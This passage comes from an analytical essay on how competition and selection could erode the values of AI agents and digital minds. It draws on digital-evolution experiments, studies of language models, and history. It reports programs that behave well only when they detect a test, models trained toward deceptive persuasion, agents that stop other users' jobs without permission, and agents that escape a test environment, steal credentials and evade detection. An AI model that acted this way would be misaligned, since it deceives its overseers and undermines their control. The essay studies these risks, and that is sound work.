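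In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave similar programs a limited supply of energy and an instruction for stealing it from a partner. A fifth of the stolen energy was lost. Stealing left a program with more energy than its partner, but it remained rare because heavy stealing used up the energy both programs needed to run and copy themselves.

They examined the cause in a simpler model. When two cooperators meet, each gains 2 units of energy. When a thief meets a cooperator, the thief gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. When two thieves meet, each loses half a unit. With the same payoffs, thieves take over if the energy agents have after meeting determines which of them copies itself, but cooperators take over if the energy they had beforehand determines it.

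When some locations received much more energy than others, programs that met random partners remained simple and short of energy, while those that met only their neighbours became more complex. Cooperation here meant only that programs didn't steal energy. They still reproduced by overwriting each other.

### Minds that can see selection coming

RNA has no foresight, so it cannot keep a gene for later use. If Spiegelman's group had ended the experiment by testing whether the RNA could infect bacteria, every strand in the last tube would have failed. A mind that knew about such a test in advance would have a reason to keep the genes. But a strand that kept them would still have been lost long before the 74th transfer, because knowing about the test wouldn't make a long strand copy any faster. Foresight helps if a mind can use it to reduce the competitive disadvantage of its values, as the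 Eudaimonians do by postponing their good lives, or to persuade its rivals to slow down.

Checking copies for errors would have made a big difference in Tierra, where a single flipped bit could produce a parasite. Such checks might also leave room for more complex minds. When Cicala and colleagues replaced evolved copying with automatic, exact copying, their programs solved more of the hard tasks. Digital minds could catch nearly all accidental changes, but a mind that wanted to multiply could write a parasite on purpose.

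The largest difference is that minds can agree on rules, which RNA and simple programs can't do. The rules the experimenters set strongly influenced what evolved, including how programs shared processor time in Tierra and when copying took place in the model by Jha and colleagues. This supports the hope that a civilization could protect its values by choosing its rules well.

Good rules may be hard to write. Ray stopped programs from overwriting each other, but he still let them read and run each other's code, and parasites evolved to do so. Cicala and colleagues penalised programs that ran for a long time while solving their tasks. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early only when they detected an input that was nearly always present during the test and absent during reproduction. A civilization that tested its members' values could end up selecting for good behaviour during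 tests.

Ray could also change Tierra's rules whenever he liked, and no program could bribe, outvote or replace him. No member of a successor civilization could count on having that kind of power.

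## Language models that compete

The programs in Tierra had no purpose except to copy themselves. Language models are AI systems that learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing, and developers also train them to be honest, helpful and careful. Researchers can therefore measure whether competition weakens those traits.

Selection, drift, training pressure and group dynamics could all weaken an AI successor civilization's values. Under training pressure, a developer adjusts a model towards whatever wins. Group dynamics can lead a team of well-behaved agents to do something that none of them would do alone.

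### Winning customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on training pressure. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, for three markets, in which the models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

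Afterwards, the trained models competed against the untrained originals on new material, and another AI system checked all the texts for false claims and other harms. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 percent of its contests.

| Market and model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
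| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models. Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

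The paper's abstract uses relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute changes. Its "188.6% more disinformation" refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent on social media. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another. In sales, it lists a 6.3 percent gain with a 14 percent rise in deception, but deception rose only 5.7 percent in the run that produced that gain.

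El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and keep to the facts they were given, but the harm increased anyway. The instructions may still have reduced the harm, and one could check this by training the same models without them.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, education and income instead of personality, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation stayed the same on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

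Lying probably accounted for only part of that gain. The checker flagged 2.6 percent of the trained Llama's pitches. Even if all of those won only because of a false claim, they would explain less than half of the 5.9 points. A seller that learned everything except the lies could have kept most of the gain, so honesty seems to be a small handicap in this market.

### Populations under selection

El and Zou changed individual models, and no agent in their experiment died out or multiplied. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested selection directly. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer,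 right or wrong.

Each agent started with 1,000 units. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt they made by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market that punished mistakes, but fell from 37 to 10 percent in the market that charged for tokens, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. By the end, prompts in the second market contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". The model multiplies large numbers much better when it writes out its working, but this used up tokens.

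The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the rules, so they could not have planned any of this. To check whether the rewriting alone could explain the collapse, the researchers ran a version in which they replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy in that version rose, if anything, so selection caused the collapse.

This adds a danger that is easy to miss in the share formula. A value that doesn't itself put its holder at a disadvantage may still disappear because it depends on something that does. If a digital mind could be fair to others only by thinking slowly, for example, a market that charged for thinking time would select against fairness. The handicap *c* has to include the disadvantages of everything a value depends on.

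Other experiments have tested whether selection favours agents that cooperate. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. More successful strategies spread through the population. The study found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. However, agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with aggressive populations in up to 77 percent of runs from some lopsided starting mixtures. The company that made the model was the strongest predictor of the outcome.

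The 2025 paper *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested selection in games where players submit programs that can read each other's code. It started with equal numbers of agents that aimed to cooperate, to deceive or simply to maximize their own payoff. In one of the games, the payoff maximizers took over the population for most starting mixtures, so neither deception nor a commitment to cooperation was the winning trait.

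Selection could also act on AI systems through the people who use them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant and tended to copy more successful users. After 2,000 generations, no single choice had taken over. The populations fluctuated around a typical mixture, partly because random changes kept bringing back choices that had died out.

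### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that improves itself can lose good behaviour without any rival replacing it, through a form of training pressure that it applies to itself. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls this "misevolution". In one of its examples, an agent finds some useful but insecure code, adopts it as a tool and begins to leak data, even though no attacker is involved. Developers also have less control over what such an agent learns from, so they can't add examples of safe behaviour as easily.

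Competition can make agents more dishonest as they improve themselves. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Here too, each agent changed itself, so the experiment shows training pressure rather than selection.

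The Darwin Gödel Machine combines self-rewriting with selection. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, it keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one and has a language model write a new version of it. The system then tests the new version's programming skill, and agents that score well are more likely to be picked for further rewriting. The system's designers chose the tests, so they decide what counts as success.

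### Goals that shift over long tasks

In research on language models, goal drift means that an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested agents on tasks with records of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted more when the task was long and required them to adapt, and when messages pushed them towards a competing goal.

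Newer models resist this pressure better but can pick up drift from other models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximize a simulated fund's profits, then sent them messages urging them to invest in companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its profit goal, while the newer models kept to it almost perfectly for 30 steps.

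The researchers then had each newer model take over from GPT-4o-mini partway through the task and showed it the full record of GPT-4o-mini's lapses. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed during the task, only GPT-5.1 recovered every time. Many of the others correctly identified the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but never sold the stocks they had bought for the old one.

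No agent gained an advantage from these lapses, so they are drift, not selection. Such drift still matters for a civilization whose members inherit the records and unfinished projects of earlier versions. Accurate copying would not help if the records already contained the error. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may well recover more reliably.

### Why teams can behave worse than their members

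A team of agents can produce a bad result even when every agent in it has good values. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to catch at least 27 cases. The goals conflicted because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only those 27 patients and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many deaths to accept to save money.

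With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. More capable models didn't always have a wider gap, though. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

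Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer concentrated on its own part, so the team was less likely to test the finished program on real data. Agents that noticed a danger often ignored it, made excuses or left it for another agent. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but much less in the recommender task.

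Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of it. The safety lead made the team more likely to test the program and fix what it found, whereas the document seems to have made everyone's decisions more cautious.

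*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents in which each agent served a different user. The users had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The study compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users.

With the shared computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, many agents stopped acting. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent.

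Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario. If operators kept whichever agents produced the most, they might therefore select for agents that interfere with others' jobs, though the experiment didn't show that interference caused the better results.

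In another setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a special request, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The assistants nearly always sent the request to whichever agent placed the order, but that agent often placed it before reading the message. A rule that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 percent for simply trying again. Putting one agent in charge of the order fixed hardly more than trying again. In the computing budget setting, however, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator once they had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value.

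Neither study involved selection, because no agent lost its place to a more successful rival. Both concern failures of organization that better rules can largely fix. For the stability requirement, they imply that checking each member's values is not enough, because a successor civilization could act badly as a whole even if every member passed.

### Natural selection or breeding?

The argument that selection will make AI selfish comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He claims that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who repay favours, and Hendrycks doubts that advanced AI systems would be in such circumstances with humans. He also thinks AI systems would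 change much faster than humans. He therefore expects the most selfish and ruthless systems to win.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands AI systems' influence at humans' expense. A system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI is selfish in this sense, even if it only meant to help.

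The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), they point out that dog breeding meets the conditions too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, which produced meek, obedient animals. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Companies decide which AI systems to build, release and discard, and they want systems that customers find useful, so Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated.

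They add that engineers redesign systems in large jumps and borrow features from one another's products. Natural selection builds complex adaptations through many small changes along separate lines of descent, so it is less able to build them in AI systems. But domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

A system might pretend to be tame until nobody could discard it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the one before, without the developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no good reason to expect this.

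The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), they similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They argue that AI is moving towards the second, since anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published it. Breeders also select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control the animals they breed.

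Boudry answers that breeding by many independent people is still breeding, and that thousands of breeders produced medieval dogs and crops. Decades of selection for skill have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster but no harder to switch off. He also cites the view that companies now compete to make their models better behaved.

The experiments show a weakness in the domestication argument. Breeders can select only for what they notice and care about. The audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* chose the texts they liked, and in most cases this led to more falsehoods, which they didn't want. The market that charged for tokens produced agents that gave quick, wrong answers. Darwin called such side effects "unconscious selection", and Boudry and Friederich mention it as a stage between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Human control over reproduction makes a drive for dominance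 less likely, but it doesn't protect values that buyers can't observe.

### What would turn breeding into wild selection

Animals go feral when they escape human control and choose their own mates. AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without human approval, passed their variations on to those copies, and could keep running without an owner to pay for them. To run without an owner, an agent would need to earn or steal enough money to rent computers before somebody shut it down.

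Suppose an agent earns *e* dollars a month, costs *r* dollars a month to run, and spends everything left over on copies of itself at *k* dollars each. If it survives for *L* months on average, the number of copies it makes is

*N* = *L* × (*e* − *r*) ÷ *k*

The lineage grows if *N*, the average number of copies each agent makes, is above 1 and dies out if it stays below. If each agent earns $300 a month, costs $200 a month to run and pays $500 per copy, agents that last a year make 2.4 copies each. If defenders cut the average life to four months, *N* falls to 0.8 and the population shrinks. But a variant that hides well enough to last six months makes 1.2 copies and spreads. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that incomplete control favours variants that evade it, and they compare this effect to antibiotic resistance.

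The population of agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market survived only because the researchers gave each replacement agent a fresh 1,000 units. When the market opened, the average agent wrote 309 tokens to earn 100 units, a rate that would bankrupt it in five rounds. At the end, the average was still 160 tokens. Without the extra units, agents would have had to write fewer than 100 tokens or find a better market, so selection on them would have been harsher.

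Boudry wrote in 2026 that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents do not reproduce on their own in the wild. He expects self-copying AI to get loose eventually, by accident or because someone releases it. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that present language models have no interest of their own in being copied, because deceiving people does not affect a deployed model's future spread.

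A reader of that essay objected that it was already out of date, and described a 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents stole credentials and moved their operations between public services over a weekend to avoid detection. Paliskara and colleagues also mention this incident, along with a swarm of agents that took over a public wiki.

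The Hugging Face agents escaped their enclosure and stayed active outside it, which is part of going feral, but they were trying to complete a security task that people had given them. Wild selection would begin if such agents kept running after the task ended, paid their own running costs and left modified copies that did the same. An agent's success at evading defenders would then affect how many descendants it had, and Boudry's point about deployed models would no longer hold.

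Boudry doubts that even this would be a catastrophe. Computer viruses and the software that fights them have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning for good, and he expects tame AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. He still supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents. According to HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, Müller and his co-authors go further and recommend that central human control over AI reproduction be "absolute and complete".

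A successor civilization could not rely on human control of either kind. However, Boudry and Friederich note that AI systems that escape human breeding would not necessarily be subject to blind selection. They might be intelligent enough to plan their own evolution and decide which traits to keep. Even then, a group that bred itself for kindness could have to compete with one that bred itself for growth.

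## Farmers and states under competitive pressure

Human societies have competed with one another for thousands of years, so history offers some evidence on whether competition overrides what people would choose. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The result must differ significantly and lastingly from what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand if they could have controlled it, though it need not be bad. Markets and elections that people set up on purpose don't count, nor does a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied. Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between separate powers or a strong defensive advantage might prevent such a future, but his main historical example comes from a time when global coordination was impossible.

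### How farming spread

Farming gets more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so it could support more people. When farmers and foragers fought over land, the farmers tended to win, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. Suppose a valley can feed either 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. If poor health made each farmer only half as useful in a fight, the farmers would still have the strength of 500 foragers. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone in the world was a farmer.

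The writer Jared Diamond called the move to farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. The social scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that the health and welfare of the median human probably fell during the long period between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

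The evidence for this account varies by region. Assadi calls it a plausible interpretation of genetic results from the early 1990s. Ancient DNA has since strengthened it for Europe, where the first farmers descended largely from people who had lived in what is now Turkey. In parts of the Near East, however, early farmers descended mainly from local foragers, so farming there did not begin with outsiders taking the land.

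Many early farmers' skeletons show poor growth, bad teeth or signs of infection, but the pattern varies with the region and the crop. Skeletons are also hard to interpret because disease takes time to mark bone. A damaged skeleton may belong to someone strong enough to live with an illness for years, since a person who died of it within a week would have undamaged bones.

Competition with farmers can't explain why the first farmers started, because there were no others to compete with. Some foragers presumably planted crops because it looked worthwhile at the time, and they could not have known what a diet of grain would do to their descendants. Ignorance may therefore have caused part of the harm that this account attributes to competition. Assadi allows for this when he says that humanity would need far more knowledge, as well as better coordination, to choose its future. Competition matters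 most in the later stages, because once a band's neighbours farmed, its preference for foraging was not enough to let it keep its land.

### Rivalry between states

States also have to compete with their neighbors. *Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), is about how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states. In July 2025, MacInnes presented related joint work with Dafoe, on the history of "technologically provoked welfare erosion", at a workshop about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work.

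*Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, an attendee's notes (Schaeffer, 2025), sets out the argument that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well the society competes, so competition selects among institutions over time. If a new technology gives an advantage to institutions that limit people's welfare, those institutions can spread, even if the technology looked harmless when it arrived.

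Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The premises are hard to deny, but on their own they don't imply that welfare will fall. If healthy, educated and loyal populations win wars, the same selection will improve people's lives. The argument depends on whether treating people well is an advantage or a handicap given the technology of the time.

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states became more responsive to their people because they depended on their people for soldiers and taxes. *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt 1994) attributes the success of sovereign territorial states partly to economic rationalization, including common weights and measures, which accompanied a greater capacity to wage war. Common measures presumably helped merchants as well as tax collectors.

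More recent pressure has had mixed effects. According to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), democracies with strong allies responded to military threats after 1945 by lowering taxes at first and moving public spending towards social programmes. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes and took as much wealth as they could. But these states had powerful allies, and norms against seizing territory had grown stronger, so falling behind was probably less dangerous than in earlier centuries.

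Domestic politics may also explain behavior that is blamed on rivalry between states. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions Tilly's claim that foreign competition makes rulers extract more from their people. Rulers also face rivals at home, which gives them a reason to collect all the resources they can whether or not a foreign army threatens. If this is right, peace between states would not be enough to stop a government from extracting all it can from its citizens.

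### Japan's two centuries of choice

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe agreed with the old claim that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone to walk through it, but he said that military and economic competition does force them. Many groups can ignore a new technology until one of them uses it to gain an advantage. The others must then adopt it or gradually lose resources to that group.

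Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years. They kept a feudal order with the samurai at the top and wanted little contact with the outside world. Dafoe says that the shogunate brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. This slightly exaggerates the loss, because Japanese craftsmen went on making matchlocks in small numbers, and farmers used them to scare animals off their crops. Still, Japan stopped improving its weapons while Europe continued to improve its own.

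In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to signal surrender, and promised to return in a year with more ships. About 15 years of upheaval followed. A new government under the emperor then sent people abroad to study Western industry, and within several decades Japan was a great power.

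Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the sea had long protected Japan from invasion, whereas a country on the open steppes of Asia would have felt the threat much sooner. The Tokugawa order lasted until foreign ships made Japan easy to attack.

It is less clear that Japan's people lost by the change. The shoguns had chosen isolation, and most of their subjects had no say in it. The reforms that followed Perry's visit abolished the samurai's legal privileges, which many commoners had little reason to miss. Competition can override a ruler's choice without going against what most people would have wanted, so a historian measuring value erosion has to ask whose values eroded.

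Dafoe's other, milder example is British electricity. British towns used to have their own power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited the country's ideas of local democracy. Dafoe says this lasted until the Second World War, when the expense became excessive and Britain moved towards a national grid. But Parliament had set up a board to build such a grid in 1926, so peacetime costs must have been a large part of the reason for the change.

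Cases as clear as Japan are rare, partly because governments that foresee a threat reform before it defeats them. Dafoe compares them to engineers who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building aircraft and watching them crash. The records of government meetings will then be full of ideas about progress and national greatness. One historian may conclude that these ideas caused the reform, while another may conclude that competition caused it by shaping the ideas.

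*Technological Change and the International System* examines two hundred years of data from many countries and finds that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Government policies to promote adoption were also associated with worries about rising competition. This supports the first half of Dafoe's mechanism, that rivals push one another to adopt new technologies, but it doesn't show whether adoption left people better off.

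### Two states or many

Liam Patell, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, replied to MacInnes at the same workshop using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the successful ones multiply or attract imitators. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he concluded that under certain conditions, such as when only two states are competing, there can be equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare. In an equilibrium, no state can do better for itself by changing its strategy alone.

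A simple example, separate from Patell's model, shows one way the number of states could matter. Each year, every state either protects its citizens or squeezes them to build up its army. Each government gets 10 points a year if all the states protect and 6 if they all squeeze. A state that squeezes while the rest protect gets its own 6 points and seizes another 6 from each of the others. After that, all the others squeeze too, for as long as the rivalry lasts.

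With two states, the first to squeeze gets 12 points in the first year, a gain of 2, and then loses 4 points in every later year. This is a bad bargain if the rivalry is likely enough to continue. With more states, there are more victims in the first year, so the temptation is greater:

| Number of states | Points in the first year of squeezing | Yearly chance of the rivalry continuing that is needed to deter it |
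|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 33 percent |
| 3 | 18 | 67 percent |
| 10 | 60 | 93 percent |

The happy equilibrium depends on optimistic assumptions. Each state must notice quickly when another starts to squeeze, and must survive long enough to retaliate. If the first year's advantage is enough to win a war, having two states instead of ten makes neither of them safer. Both governments must also care about their citizens, because a power maximizer in charge of either state would squeeze from the start.

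The example has a second equilibrium, in which every state squeezes its citizens. A state that began to protect its citizens while its one rival kept squeezing would get 4 points instead of 6. So although states that start out protecting their citizens can continue to do so, a state that already squeezes has no reason to stop on its own. Showing that a good equilibrium exists therefore only partly answers MacInnes, who is concerned with how states come to leave it.

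### Institutions that need people

States have often needed people, and so have gained from treating them well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what will happen when states no longer need people. They argue that people keep economies, governments and cultures roughly in line with human wishes partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

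In their coffee example, a shopper can rely on finding coffee because many people grow, ship and brew it, mostly out of self-interest. Shoppers have the money to pay them mainly because shoppers can do useful work themselves. In the United States, about 60 percent of output has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers by default, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

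The same applies to governments. States need their citizens' taxes, and collecting them relies on most people paying without constant coercion. A government that badly mistreats the population from which it draws its soldiers and police risks having them refuse orders or let a revolt succeed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly argues that dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce to stay in power. An army of machines loyal to one person would remove that constraint.

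A government's dependence on its people can even change the regime. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both into democracies after two generations. By contrast, "rentier states" get most of their income from sources such as oil. They can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing out the money, and they have less need to listen to anyone else. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position.

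Competition makes it hard to refuse the change. A country that kept humans in charge of its defence and economic planning could fall behind one that handed more of both to AI. The pressures would also reinforce one another. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and publicity, making it harder for voters to protect the remaining jobs.

Culture would also lose a safeguard if AI systems could spread and maintain ideologies. So far, an ideology that killed or impoverished too many of its followers has tended to run out of people to carry it on.

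None of this requires an AI system to plot against anyone. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever, with low crime and good public services. Elections would continue, but decisions would depend less and less on them. In the worse outcome, people would be unable to afford land, energy or food, because machines could use these resources more profitably.

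People might not notice and object in time. One reason, according to Sahoo (2026) in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, is that governments prioritise visible crises over hidden structural risks. In this account, that short-sightedness itself helps push people out of decisions.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of industrial history, in which property rights and freedom of contract made industrial growth possible and democracy then built the welfare state for those whom growth would have left behind. Liberal societies kept finding improvements through industrialization, electrification and the digital revolution, though nobody could have predicted the details. A nineteenth-century coal miner, for example, could not have imagined the job of an ultrasound technician.

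This record is good evidence that free societies can adapt to new technology. But in each of those upheavals, states and employers still needed most people to work, so either liberal institutions or the need for labour could have protected people. Von Knebel observes that democracy has been the exception in history and has depended on an unusual set of conditions.

Oil-rich countries can help separate the two explanations because their governments depend less on workers. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one as the state has become very rich. This suggests that good institutions can survive after a government loses some of the dependence on workers that sustained them. The test is limited because the Norwegian state still relies on its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

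David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, helped organize the 2025 workshop. He told the Schwartz Reisman Institute afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, a post by one of the organizers, describes the best available plan as basically "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

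A successor civilization would depend on its members' work, so its institutions might treat them well for the same reason states have treated people well. But this would protect only members who remained useful. Once somebody built a cheaper worker, eudaemonic agents that spent much of their time on friendship or art would be in roughly the same position as the humans in Kulveit's scenario.

### Why the modern era may mislead

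Competition can look like a weak force in rich countries today. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably help their economies. Political constitutions and religions also still reflect decisions that particular people made long ago. He gives two reasons why this freedom from competitive pressure may not last.

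The first is that income per person is now far above subsistence, so societies can sustain practices that put them at a disadvantage. If fixed resources can yield only limited wealth, economic growth must eventually end, and a Malthusian economy might then return. Among humans this could take a very long time, since birth rates have fallen in most of the world. A society of digital minds could use up its surplus within months, as Hanson's emulations would.

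Assadi's second reason is that technology now changes too fast for selection to eliminate less competitive institutions. The old complaint that generals always fight the last war makes sense only if the next war will be different. An institution that is an advantage in one technological era may become useless in the next before it has replaced its rivals.

By the share formula, a value that starts with 99 percent of a society and has a disadvantage of 1 percent a year takes 914 years to almost disappear. If a new technology removes the disadvantage after 50 years, 98.4 percent of the society still holds the value. Farming had thousands of years of slow technological change in which to spread, far longer than any modern practice has had.

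If technological progress eventually slows or stops, selection will again have time to take effect, and whatever wins may then stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also do lasting damage before then by changing what people or digital minds want. Assadi points out that even if they later found a way to stop competing and choose their future deliberately, they would be choosing with values that competition had already altered.

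Fast technological change gives less protection when competitors can copy one another. Japan's leaders saw the steamships and reorganized the country within a generation, before selection could replace its population with the descendants of better-armed foreigners. Digital minds could imitate a successful rival even faster, and they could also reproduce faster. If each period in the formula were an hour instead of a year, 914 periods would take 38 days, so a new technology would have to arrive every few weeks to keep selection from finishing.

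## Groups of copies that share one set of values

A government of digital minds could fill every post with copies of one mind it had already tested, whereas a human government can't choose what the next generation will believe. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) uses "superorganism", a word usually applied to ant colonies and beehives, to mean a group of related emulations who are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He expects competition to favour such groups, and their values could be unusually stable.

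### Why loyal copies get more done

People work unevenly because they get tired, bored and distracted, and need sleep. A group of emulations could save a worker's state at regular intervals and find the saved state in which she worked best. For each short job, the group would start a copy from that state, then delete it and give the hardware to a fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. For a longer job, the worker would learn what she needed to know, and the group would then save her state and copy it for each part of the work.

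The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the one that learned best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, although most changes would probably leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. Emulations who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape these experiments.

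Some minds might accept deletion willingly, as Hanson also expected. Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory and character, which a recent copy would largely preserve. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other minds might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an emulation who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to make them care about one another, since she cares about all of them.

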